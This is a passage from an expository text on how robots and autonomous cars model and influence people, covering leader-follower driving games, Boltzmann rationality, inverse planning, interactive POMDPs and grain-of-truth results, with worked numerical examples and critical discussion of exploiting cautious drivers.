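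$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H), \qquad \mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big).$$

Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The leader chooses the equilibrium, so the model needs no separate rule to select one. In the merging game, the car predicts that the person will yield if it nudges, so it picks the equilibrium worth 5 to itself.

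To improve its plan, the car needs to know how the driver's response would shift if it changed the plan slightly. At the driver's optimum, a small change in their own actions makes no difference to their reward, so the derivative of $R_H$ with respect to $\mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

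The last factor measures how much the car's move changes what the driver gains from an action such as braking a little harder. The bracketed factor measures how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its peak. The car uses this formula to adjust its plan in small steps, carries out the first action, observes again and replans. For the car, the problem is again an MDP with the driver as part of the dynamics, but the car now calculates the driver's response from the driver's goal.

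The driver's reward function combined a few features, including speed, lane position, heading and distance from other cars. The researchers estimated their weights from one person's driving in a simulator, then tested the planner on ten licensed drivers who used a steering wheel and pedals. In each of three scenarios, they compared a car rewarded only for its own progress and safety with one also rewarded for a particular effect on the driver. The second car produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of drivers when rewarded for slowing them down, and straddled two lanes so that they went round it when rewarded for moving them sideways. At an intersection, where it was rewarded if the driver went first, it reversed slightly and the driver went. All three effects on the drivers were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), although real drivers reacted less neatly than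 simulated ones that fitted the model exactly.

The study shows that a car can change what drivers do in a simulator. It doesn't show that traffic flows better as a result, since the comparison was with a car that wasn't trying to affect anyone. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, comes closer to showing this, as it found that planning around the driver's likely response was more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle. The model assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over the next few moments and won't try to influence it in turn, which would fail against an adversary.

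### Better actions are likelier, not certain

A driver who always best-responds yields every time the car nudges. Real drivers sometimes don't, and a car that rules this out is dangerous. The usual remedy is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value to them. For a single choice,

$$P(h \mid s,a) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r_H(s,a,h)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\beta\, r_H(s,a,h')}}.$$

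The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach a best response. When the person makes a sequence of decisions, the total future reward replaces $r_H$.

With $\beta = 1$, the driver in the merging game yields with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{0})$, or about 0.27, if the car waits, and $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.95, if it nudges. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts that they will hold their present speed. It therefore values nudging at −2 and waiting at −1, so it waits. A car that models the driver's response calculates an expected reward for nudging of 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 2, or about 4.7, so it nudges.

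A planner might also use a fixed figure of 0.27, estimated from occasions when the car waited. It would value nudging at −0.12 and correctly choose to nudge, but only by a small margin. If the penalty for aborting were 4 instead of 2, it would value nudging at −1.58 and wait, whereas the car that models the response would still value nudging at 4.57.

If $\beta$ is lowered to 0.2, the probability of yielding to a nudge falls to about 0.65, and nudging is worth 2.52. The car still nudges, even though more than a third of drivers will hold their speed, because a failed merge carries only a small penalty in the example so far. If one in a hundred of those failures ended in a crash that lost the car a further 2,000 points, nudging would still be worth 3.72 with $\beta = 1$, but it would be worth −4.57 with $\beta = 0.2$, and the car should wait. The car's behaviour can therefore depend on $\beta$,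 which describes how reliably other people act on their goals.

That parameter is hard to estimate separately from the driver's rewards, because dividing $\beta$ by five has the same effect on the formula as dividing all the rewards by five. A driver with $\beta = 0.2$ might therefore be inattentive or might not mind near misses very much, and we cannot tell which from choices in this one game.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several principled arguments for the exponential form. One is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one with the fewest added assumptions, given certain constraints from observed behaviour. Another is that it follows from a model in which a person must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper still argues for alternatives, because people fall short of optimal behaviour in ways that no amount of noise can reproduce.

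### Habits, near-duplicates and short horizons

The Boltzmann-rational model treats the noise in a person's choices as independent each time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem this causes with the example of a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes A four days in a row. If the reward function is known and fixed, the model still predicts B for the fifth day with as much confidence as on the first, because past actions don't change its prediction once the present state is given. Likewise, the model would predict that a driver who has refused to yield to ten nudges will yield to the eleventh with probability 0.95.

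Laidlaw and Dragan solve this by applying the exponential to whole policies. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, a person has that policy with probability proportional to $e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, and the agent revises these probabilities as it observes the person. As a simplified example, suppose each driver has a policy of either yielding to nudges or holding speed, and departs from it one time in twenty. Before any observation, the model gives the policy of holding speed a probability of 0.05. This rises to 0.49 after the driver refuses to yield once and to 0.95 after a second refusal, when the predicted chance that the driver will yield next time is only about one in ten.

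Real tasks have too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate plausible ones. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the method predicted real players far better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality, and about as well as a model that had learned by imitation from much more data. It adapted to a player within a single game of under three minutes. The method still assumes that people are close to optimal, which they seem to be in this game. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) instead lets $\beta$ vary with the state, so that someone can be reliable in one situation and erratic in another.

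Another problem is that the predictions of Boltzmann rationality depend on how the modeller lists the options. It uses an assumption from the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory of choice, that the relative probability of two options does not depend on what else is available. Suppose the modeller of the merging game lists "hold speed" three times, as three barely different speeds with the same rewards. The predicted chance of yielding to a nudge then falls from 0.95 to 0.87, and the chance of yielding to a waiting car falls from 0.27 to 0.11, even though the driver has not changed.

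Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with 80 people who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, because it counts the right-hand side three times. The actual figure was 41%. The researchers' own model divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, and predicts 47.5%. That fits much better, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to show whether the small remaining gap is real.

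This matters for robots because paths through space form a continuum. There is no natural list of distinct options, and some regions always contain more near-duplicates than others.

The standard model also assumes that people look as far ahead as the planner does. A driver with a short horizon may not register the 4-point penalty for holding speed until the cars are nearly touching. Until then they behave as if the car were waiting, and yield with probability 0.27. A model can also assume too little foresight. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) reports simulations in which a robot and a pedestrian crossed paths. Both took shorter, smoother routes when the model included the pedestrian's own predictions. Without them, the forecasts of where the pedestrian might go spread out and the robot became overcautious. Having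 the robot look further ahead did not make up for this.

### Losses and framing

Behavioural economists have a further objection to the reward function itself. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point $r$, and losses weigh more. With typical estimates of the parameters, an outcome $o$ is worth

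$$v(o) = \begin{cases}(o-r)^{0.88} & \text{if } o \ge r,\\ -2.25\,(r-o)^{0.88} & \text{if } o < r.\end{cases}$$

People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the usual formula for losses, they treat a 10% chance as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 77%.

With these values, a driver's reference point changes how likely they are to yield in the merging example, even though the outcomes in the table stay the same. A driver who regards the gap as already theirs experiences yielding as a loss of 2.25 and yields to a waiting car with probability 0.10. A driver who had accepted losing the gap experiences keeping it as a gain of 1 and yields with probability 0.27.

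In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated repeated games between players of this kind and AI agents that maximise expected reward, with two actions available to each player. Some pairings behaved almost exactly like pairs of ordinary reward maximisers. Others showed anomalies that theory predicts, or behaved in ways that surprised the researchers. No people took part, and the researchers present the work as an early analytical framework, not as a model that predicts behaviour.

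Waldner and colleagues' theoretical background strengthens Dragan's complaint about equilibria. When players maximise expected reward, a random mix of two equally good actions is as good as either, and the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium relies on this. It no longer holds when a person distorts probabilities, so a game between that person and an AI agent may have no Nash equilibrium. Waldner and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion, an equilibrium in the players' beliefs, which is guaranteed to exist.

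### People who ignore the robot

Everything so far assumes that the person has noticed the agent and wants to avoid it. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh study people they call unconcerned, who have not noticed the robot or leave safety entirely to it. Their model of a pedestrian adds up the distance still to go, the effort of moving, and a term for being close to the robot, $c\,\theta_3 e^{-\theta_4 d}$. Here $d$ is the distance between the person and the robot, $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ are positive constants, and $c$ is 1 for a concerned person and 0 for an unconcerned one. The robot estimates $c$ from how the person moves and allows for some random behaviour. It accepts only plans whose predicted collision probability stays below a limit, which is 5% in the simulations.

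In the merging game, a driver who has not noticed the car ignores the 4-point penalty and yields with probability 0.27 whatever the car does. With the same crash risk as before and $\beta = 1$, nudging in front of such a driver is worth about −14.7, compared with 3.72 for an attentive one. If the car cannot tell which kind of driver it is facing, it should nudge only when fewer than about a quarter of drivers are inattentive. In the experiment by Stratton and colleagues, people stacking blocks hardly made way for a small robot, which suggests that this share can be high when people are busy.

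### Taking advantage of cautious drivers

A moral objection to the leader-follower model is that the car does best against the drivers who most want to prevent an accident, because it relies on them to prevent it. Suppose that a near miss lowers a timid driver's reward by 8 points and a bold driver's by 1. With the crash risk included and $\beta = 1$, nudging in front of the timid driver is worth 4.98 to the car, and nudging in front of the bold one is worth −8.5. A car that could tell them apart would always cut off the timid driver and wait for the bold one.

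Dorsa Sadigh, who led the driving work, gives a partly practical answer. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, she describes the resulting cars as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". A car too timid to leave a junction also delays everyone behind it. The evidence is better for efficiency than for safety, since the 2016 user study measured speeds, positions and who went first. Human drivers also nudge each other constantly. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a virtual-reality study of people meeting an autonomous car at intersections, quotes a description of driving as "the presentation of action, a request for reaction". But a person who makes such a request usually gives some thought to the other driver's convenience, and nothing in the car's reward function so far requires the car to do the same.

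A better reply is that the reward function is at fault, not the prediction. The robot that turned the mug also exploited a predictable human weakness, and the person was better off for it. The car that reversed at the intersection used its influence to let someone else go first. Designers can make a car considerate by adding the human driver's reward, with some weight, to the car's own.

In the original merging example, with $\beta = 1$ and no crash risk, a car that weighs the driver's reward equally with its own still nudges, because nudging gains the car 5.67 points over waiting and loses the driver 0.87 on average. But suppose that the car is in no hurry, so that merging gains it nothing and waiting loses it only 0.3. A car that counts only its own reward still nudges, because that leaves it 0.2 points better off than waiting, whereas a car that weighs both rewards equally waits, because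 nudging would still lose the driver 0.87.

This answers the objection only to the extent that the car estimates the driver's rewards accurately. It estimates them from behaviour, and a driver who yields readily out of fear behaves much like one who yields readily because they don't mind. Being cut off seriously harms the frightened driver, but a courteous car that mistakes them for a driver who doesn't mind will keep cutting them off, because it estimates that the harm is close to zero.

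## A person's goals and beliefs as hidden state

A car that mistakes a frightened driver for a relaxed one, or a distracted driver for an attentive one, has a false belief about the driver's mind. A POMDP has a place for such facts. The designer adds a variable $\varphi$ to the state for whatever matters about the driver's mind, such as where they are heading, how aggressively they drive or whether they are watching the road. The full state is then $(x,\varphi)$, where $x$ covers the positions and speeds that the car can measure. The car holds a belief $b$ over the values of $\varphi$ and treats the driver's actions as observations. If $\varphi$ stays the same during the encounter, the update after the car does $a$ and the driver does $h$ is

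$$b'(\varphi)\;\propto\;b(\varphi)\,P(h\mid x,a,\varphi).$$

Suppose attentive drivers brake with probability 0.9 when the car nudges towards their lane, distracted drivers brake with probability 0.2, and the car initially assigns each type a probability of 0.5. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.82. If they do not brake, it falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.11. If they brake at one nudge but not at another, it falls to 0.36, because failing to brake is stronger evidence of distraction than braking is of attention.

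### Planning in reverse

Somebody has to supply the 0.9 and the 0.2. A designer could count how often each kind of driver brakes, but would need new counts for every road layout. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, instead derive such probabilities from what a person is trying to do. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational and plans in an MDP in which every step has a cost until they reach their goal. Solving the MDP for each possible goal gives the probability of the observed actions under that goal, and Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities of the goals:

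$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\,P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment}).$$

If someone builds a new wall, the best plans change, and the new likelihoods follow without any new data.

Baker and colleagues proposed this as a theory of how people understand each other. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked spots. They paused the animation at various points and asked where the dot was going. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B but not to A. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a moment when its latest steps fitted both equally well. When the wall was solid, people rated A and B about equally likely after the same path. People apparently considered what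 the dot would have done if it had wanted B.

How well the theory fits depends on what goals it allows. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings, and letting the goal change occasionally raised this to 0.97. In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model correlated at 0.57 with their judgements and the changing-goal model at 0.95. But a crude rule that considers only the dot's latest step did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, at 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. In the first experiment, the rule failed mainly where the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier ones were not, so the evidence that people weigh the whole path comes from a small set of trials.

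If inverse planning assumes that a person's goal never changes, it can explain a pedestrian who doubles back only as noise. A designer who fits the model to such behaviour will get one that treats every movement as weak evidence. Letting the hidden state change adds very little computation. If an attentive driver has a 10% chance of becoming distracted at each step, and a distracted driver has the same chance of becoming attentive, a belief of 0.82 in either state falls to about 0.75 before the next observation.

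### Nudging to find out

The car may learn nothing about the other driver just by watching. While the car stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers both hold their speed, so its belief that the driver is attentive stays at 0.5. To find out which kind of driver it is dealing with, the car has to do something that the two kinds would react to differently.

In the merging game with a crash risk, merging was worth 3.72 points in front of an attentive driver and about −14.7 in front of a distracted one, while waiting was worth −1. At even odds, merging is worth about −5.5, so the car should wait. If the car can first edge towards the lane without committing itself, it can use the driver's reaction to decide. With the reaction probabilities above, merging becomes worth 0.37 on average if the driver brakes, so the car merges. If the driver does not brake, the car waits. This raises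 its expected reward from −1 to −0.25, so edging over is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than about 0.75 points. An exact solution of the POMDP would include this manoeuvre without a separate instruction to gather information, because the expected return already includes the benefit of the better decision that follows.

Exact solutions are out of reach when cars steer and accelerate continuously. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore added the incentive by hand. Their car's reward at each step is

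$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_\varphi b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the belief is, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the car's ordinary aims, including not crashing. In the example, the entropy is 1 bit before the nudge and averages 0.60 bits after it, so the car's reward for information is 0.40 if it nudges and 0 if it stays in its lane.

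The car predicted drivers' reactions with the best-response model, in which distracted drivers put less weight on avoiding collisions. Its plans included nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of them and inching into an intersection. Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car's belief was closer to the truth than the belief of a car that only watched, both when drivers were attentive and when they were distracted. The probing car also behaved more cautiously with distracted drivers, moving back into its own lane, braking less sharply or backing out of the intersection.

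The study measured the accuracy of the car's beliefs, so it doesn't show that probing made the car drive better overall. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept such probes. They also point out that a probe can change what it is meant to measure. For example, a defensive driver might become more aggressive after one. Their model cannot represent this change because it holds $\varphi$ fixed. Safety is probably the worst problem, because braking in front of a driver to test their attention is most dangerous when the driver is distracted.

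### Motion that people can read

If people infer goals by inverting a plan, a robot can choose movements that let them recognize its goal sooner. Roboticists call this legible motion. Dragan models the person's belief about the robot's goal with the same Bayesian update, and has the robot pick the path that maximizes the probability the person assigns to its true goal.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, and a person watching weights each bottle by $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the reward the robot would have lost by moving this way if that bottle were its goal. Early in the most efficient reach, $c$ might be 0 for the right bottle and 0.5 for the left, so the person gives the right bottle a probability of 0.62. If the arm swings out to the right, $c$ might be 0.3 for the right bottle and 2.3 for the left, which raises the probability to 0.88. The robot gives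 up 0.3 in reward to make its goal clearer early on. In experiments with an arm that exaggerated its motion like this, participants inferred the goal faster.

The calculation includes only the two bottles and depends only on the difference between their costs, so it does not penalise a very wide swing for being odd. A real onlooker, however, might wonder whether the robot was reaching for something else or had broken.

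Dragan and colleagues also planned a robot's routes so that a partner could predict the rest of a route after seeing its beginning. After the first step of the most efficient route, two continuations may be almost equally good, so the partner cannot tell which one the robot will choose. The robot can instead take a slightly longer route whose first step leaves only one sensible continuation. User studies suggested that people found it easier to coordinate with a robot that did this.

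In both cases the designers wrote communication into the robot's objective. Dragan thinks communication should instead follow from the robot's ordinary reward, since people who understand what a robot is doing can coordinate with it better. To derive legible motion this way, a planner needs a model in which the robot's actions affect the person's beliefs, which in turn affect the person's actions.

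### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define the interactive POMDP. The agent's belief ranges over $S \times M$, the pairs of a physical state and a model of the person, instead of over physical states alone. A model can be just a rule that maps what the person has observed to what they do. In the richer kind, the person has their own belief, reward function and means of observing and acting, and chooses the best action given these. The person's belief can in turn range over models of the agent.

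To protect the person's autonomy, the framework assumes that the agent can neither observe nor change the person's model directly. The agent can change the person's mind only by changing something they can perceive, which rules out a person who responds to the agent's policy itself.

Since the person's belief can contain a model of the agent, which contains a model of the person, the definition could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make it computable by building from the bottom. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other party's actions as noise, as when a designer sums a person into the dynamics. At level 1, it also has beliefs about a person who is at level 0. At level 2, it can model a person who has beliefs about a level-0 agent, and so on. After the agent does $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

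$$b'(s',m')\;\propto\;\sum_{s,m} b(s,m)\sum_h P(h\mid m)\,T(s,a,h,s')\,O(s',a,h,o)\sum_{o_H}O_H(s',a,h,o_H)\,\big[m'=u(m,h,o_H)\big].$$

To get $P(h\mid m)$, the agent has to solve the person's decision problem under each model $m$. The functions $T$ and $O$ work as in any POMDP, except that they depend on both parties' actions. The last sum is needed because the agent does not know what the person observed. It runs over each possible observation $o_H$, weighted by its probability $O_H$. The model $u(m,h,o_H)$ is the one that results when the person updates their belief after that observation, and the square bracket equals 1 if that model is $m'$ and 0 otherwise.

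### Two players and a tiger

The standard illustration is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the player listens, a growl seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. On the last turn, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes the player 85% sure, which is not enough, but two from the same side make them 97% sure.

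In the two-player version, the players could be an agent and a person, and each plays for their own points. Whenever either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each player hears a creak if the other opens a door and silence if the other listens, with 90% accuracy. The agent therefore benefits from predicting whether the person is about to open a door, which depends on what the person believes.

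Suppose the agent knows that the person starts with no idea where the tiger is. It solves the person's problem at that belief and finds that the person will listen. The agent listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The person also hears a growl, but the agent can't tell from which side. The agent's belief now covers four possibilities.

| | Person 85% sure of left | Person 85% sure of right |
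|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The agent is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that the person also favours the left. If both listen again and the agent hears the same thing, it becomes 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. There is then about a 70% chance that the person has heard two growls from the left and is ready to open the right-hand door, and a 4% chance that they have heard two from the right.

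An ordinary POMDP gives the person the same chance of opening a door on every turn. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this with the interactive model for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the person's belief. Their POMDP used a 10% chance for each door. In a one-turn game, the interactive model gives the same figures, so it has no advantage. In a three-turn game, after the agent has listened and heard a growl and no creak, the interactive model gives only a 3.4% chance that the person opens either door on the next turn, compared with 20% in the POMDP. The agent can therefore rely more on the growls it has heard, and its expected reward is higher. The calculation assumes a partner who behaves exactly as modelled, so it shows the value of a correct nested model but not how often such a model is correct.

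### The cost of each level

If the agent considers $M$ models at every level, it must solve on the order of $M^\ell$ POMDPs for a problem with $\ell$ levels. With ten models, that means about ten POMDPs for one level, a hundred for two and a thousand for three.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the computation by using random samples of models. The nesting remains, because each sampled model of the person contains its own sample of models of the agent. With 500 samples per level, one belief update in the tiger game took 0.15 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2. Doubling the number of samples increased the times to 0.33 seconds and 11 minutes 41 seconds. Their Pentium 4 was very slow by current standards, but even on a faster machine, a level 2 update with 500 samples would still take nearly a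 thousand times as long as a level 1 update.

Choosing better samples helps more. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to suggest which hypotheses were worth checking. In their test, one simulated player, Alice, wants to put two of ten blocks together, and another, Bob, wants to help or hinder her. To tell which Bob is doing, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. There are 45 pairs of blocks and two possible intentions, which gives 90 hypotheses. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, had already extended inverse planning to goals like Bob's, which refer to somebody else's goal.

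With the network's suggestions, checking six hypotheses gave nearly the same accuracy as checking all 90. The network correctly identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but this was enough to narrow the search. Another network, trained to predict Bob's intention directly from the players' moves, did poorly. Jha and colleagues generated Alice's and Bob's moves with the same kind of planner that the observer assumed, so this experiment tests how fast the method is, not how well it fits people.

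The number of levels of reasoning an agent needs to model depends on how many levels people use. In a guessing game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, which average 50, picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning without limit leads to 0. Many first-time players guessed near 33 or 22. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the results of many games. In their model, that average means 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and about a fifth take more.

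A person who takes one step of reasoning responds optimally to random behaviour, much like a level-0 player in an interactive POMDP, and two steps correspond roughly to level 1. On these figures, an agent at level 2 has a suitable model of about four in five people. However, the figures come mostly from abstract laboratory games, and people may reason more or less deeply about a car at a junction or a colleague they know well.

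### When the truth is not on the list

A level-2 agent has no model of the remaining fifth, who reason at level 2 or above. If it meets one of them, its belief can only settle on whichever wrong model fits best.

Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the other party's actual policy some positive probability $w$, however small. This is enough for good predictions. Suppose that the person's policy is deterministic. The agent's probability for a sequence of actions is an average over all the policies it considers, and the true policy alone contributes $w$ to the probability of what the person really does. Whatever happens, therefore,

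$$\prod_{t} P(h_t \mid \text{history up to } t)\;\ge\;w.$$

If $w$ is 1/1000, the agent can give the person's next action a probability of one half or less at most nine times in total, because a tenth time would push the product of the agent's probabilities below 1/1000. This holds however complicated the policy is, even if it isn't stationary.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) built a theory of games on this kind of learning in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and observe everyone's past actions. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. The theorem requires every player to give positive probability to any course of events that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. A "grain of truth", meaning that each prior gives some weight to the others' actual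 strategies, is enough to guarantee this. The players' predictions of future play then become arbitrarily accurate, and they end up playing almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This partly answers the complaint that a game has too many equilibria, since the players' priors and experience lead them to one without anyone having to select it.

The players learn only about what happens. A car that always waits never finds out whether a driver would have yielded, so it can stay wrong about this forever. Kalai and Lehrer also place no limit on what the players can compute, and the theorem does not supply priors that meet its condition.

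Such priors are hard to find, because a best response tends to fall outside the class of policies it responds to. Suppose the person has two actions and gains by being unpredictable, like a footballer taking a penalty. For any prediction method the agent uses, some policy always takes the action the agent considers less likely. Under this policy, each turn multiplies the product above by at most one half, so the product eventually falls below any positive $w$, and the agent's prior cannot have contained the policy. If the prediction method is computable, this policy is too, so no computable prediction method can give a grain of truth to every computable policy.

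The policy is the best response for a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who always dives towards the side where they think the shot is more likely to go, and the taker who uses it scores every time. The goalkeeper can add it to the list of policies they consider, but this changes their predictions, and a different policy will then defeat them.

Economists have proved several results of this kind. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in 1996 that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in a large class of games, if players' priors let them learn a suitably broad and comparable range of strategies, their best responses will lie outside that range. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the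 Behavior of Rational Agents*, described games in which perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs never learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. Finite nesting avoids the circularity only by placing each best response one level up, outside the class it responds to.

### Oracles and universal agents

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein (2016) found a large class of policies that does contain its own best responses, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. It includes every computable policy and the policies optimal for a Bayesian agent whose prior covers the class. They achieved this by letting policies consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. For a program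 that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below one half, the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, so the oracle should always have answered yes. If $q$ is above one half, the oracle should always have answered no. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, and the program then outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

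No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but never indicates how close they are. Even with a grain of truth, a Bayes-optimal agent can still behave badly because it may never try the action that would correct its mistake, like the car that always waits. Leike and colleagues' convergence result applies to agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current belief, acts on it for a while and then draws again. These agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment with several agents, even if the environment is initially unknown to them.

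*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that also predict their own actions. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world, whereas the paper's agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain themselves and everyone else. Their hypotheses include every computable universe, and the paper also uses reflective oracles to secure a grain of truth. These agents can predict each other consistently with no limit on how deeply their models of each other are nested, but like the oracles, they are idealised and cannot be run exactly.

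An agent that is uncertain about itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice as itself with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting, so cooperation is better when $p$ exceeds 5/7. Two copies of the same program easily meet this condition. The reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's, and causal decision theory recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria that account for such correlations, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs.

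Because a person is not a copy of the agent, the agent would have to estimate $p$ from evidence about how alike the two are. The preference for simple universes also favours similarity from the start, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description. An agent that had seen little of a person might therefore expect that person to act more like itself than they actually do.

Meulemans and colleagues see foundation models, the large networks behind current chatbots, as a practical counterpart to their agents. These models can predict actions and observations together. But when developers train such a model further with reinforcement learning, they typically use its predictive ability only as a starting point for the policy, not to forecast how the other parties will change.

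## People who anticipate the agent's policy

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state can depend on the agent's action but not on the policy that produced it. People break this assumption when they learn what an agent would do in some situation and act on that knowledge before the situation arises.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb knows that an approaching car yields with probability $p$ to anyone who steps out. Stepping out scores 1 point if the car yields and $-10$ if it does not, and waiting scores 0. The expected score for stepping out is $p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Every such pedestrian therefore waits at $p = 0.9$ and steps out at $p = 0.95$. No single action by the car causes pedestrians to go first. They step out because they anticipate what it would do, even if nobody has ever tested this particular car.

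Now suppose the car loses 1 point for each delay and 10,000 for a collision. A car that always yields loses 1 point per pedestrian, while a car with $p = 0.9$ loses nothing as long as every pedestrian knows $p$ and responds to it. But the second policy amounts to a threat to hit one in ten people who step out, and some people, such as small children, will step out regardless. If more than about one pedestrian in a thousand does so, always yielding is better even by the car's own score.

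A city could change the pedestrian's rewards instead. An expected fine of 1 point would remove the incentive to step out even at $p = 1$. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* discusses automated fines of this kind, but predicts that no Western city will adopt them and presents social disapproval as the more hopeful option.

### What happens on real streets

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Driverless cars are designed to avoid risk, so pedestrians can cross in front of them with impunity. Millard-Ball thought this might encourage cities to build neighbourhoods around pedestrians, but that slow journeys might put people off the cars.

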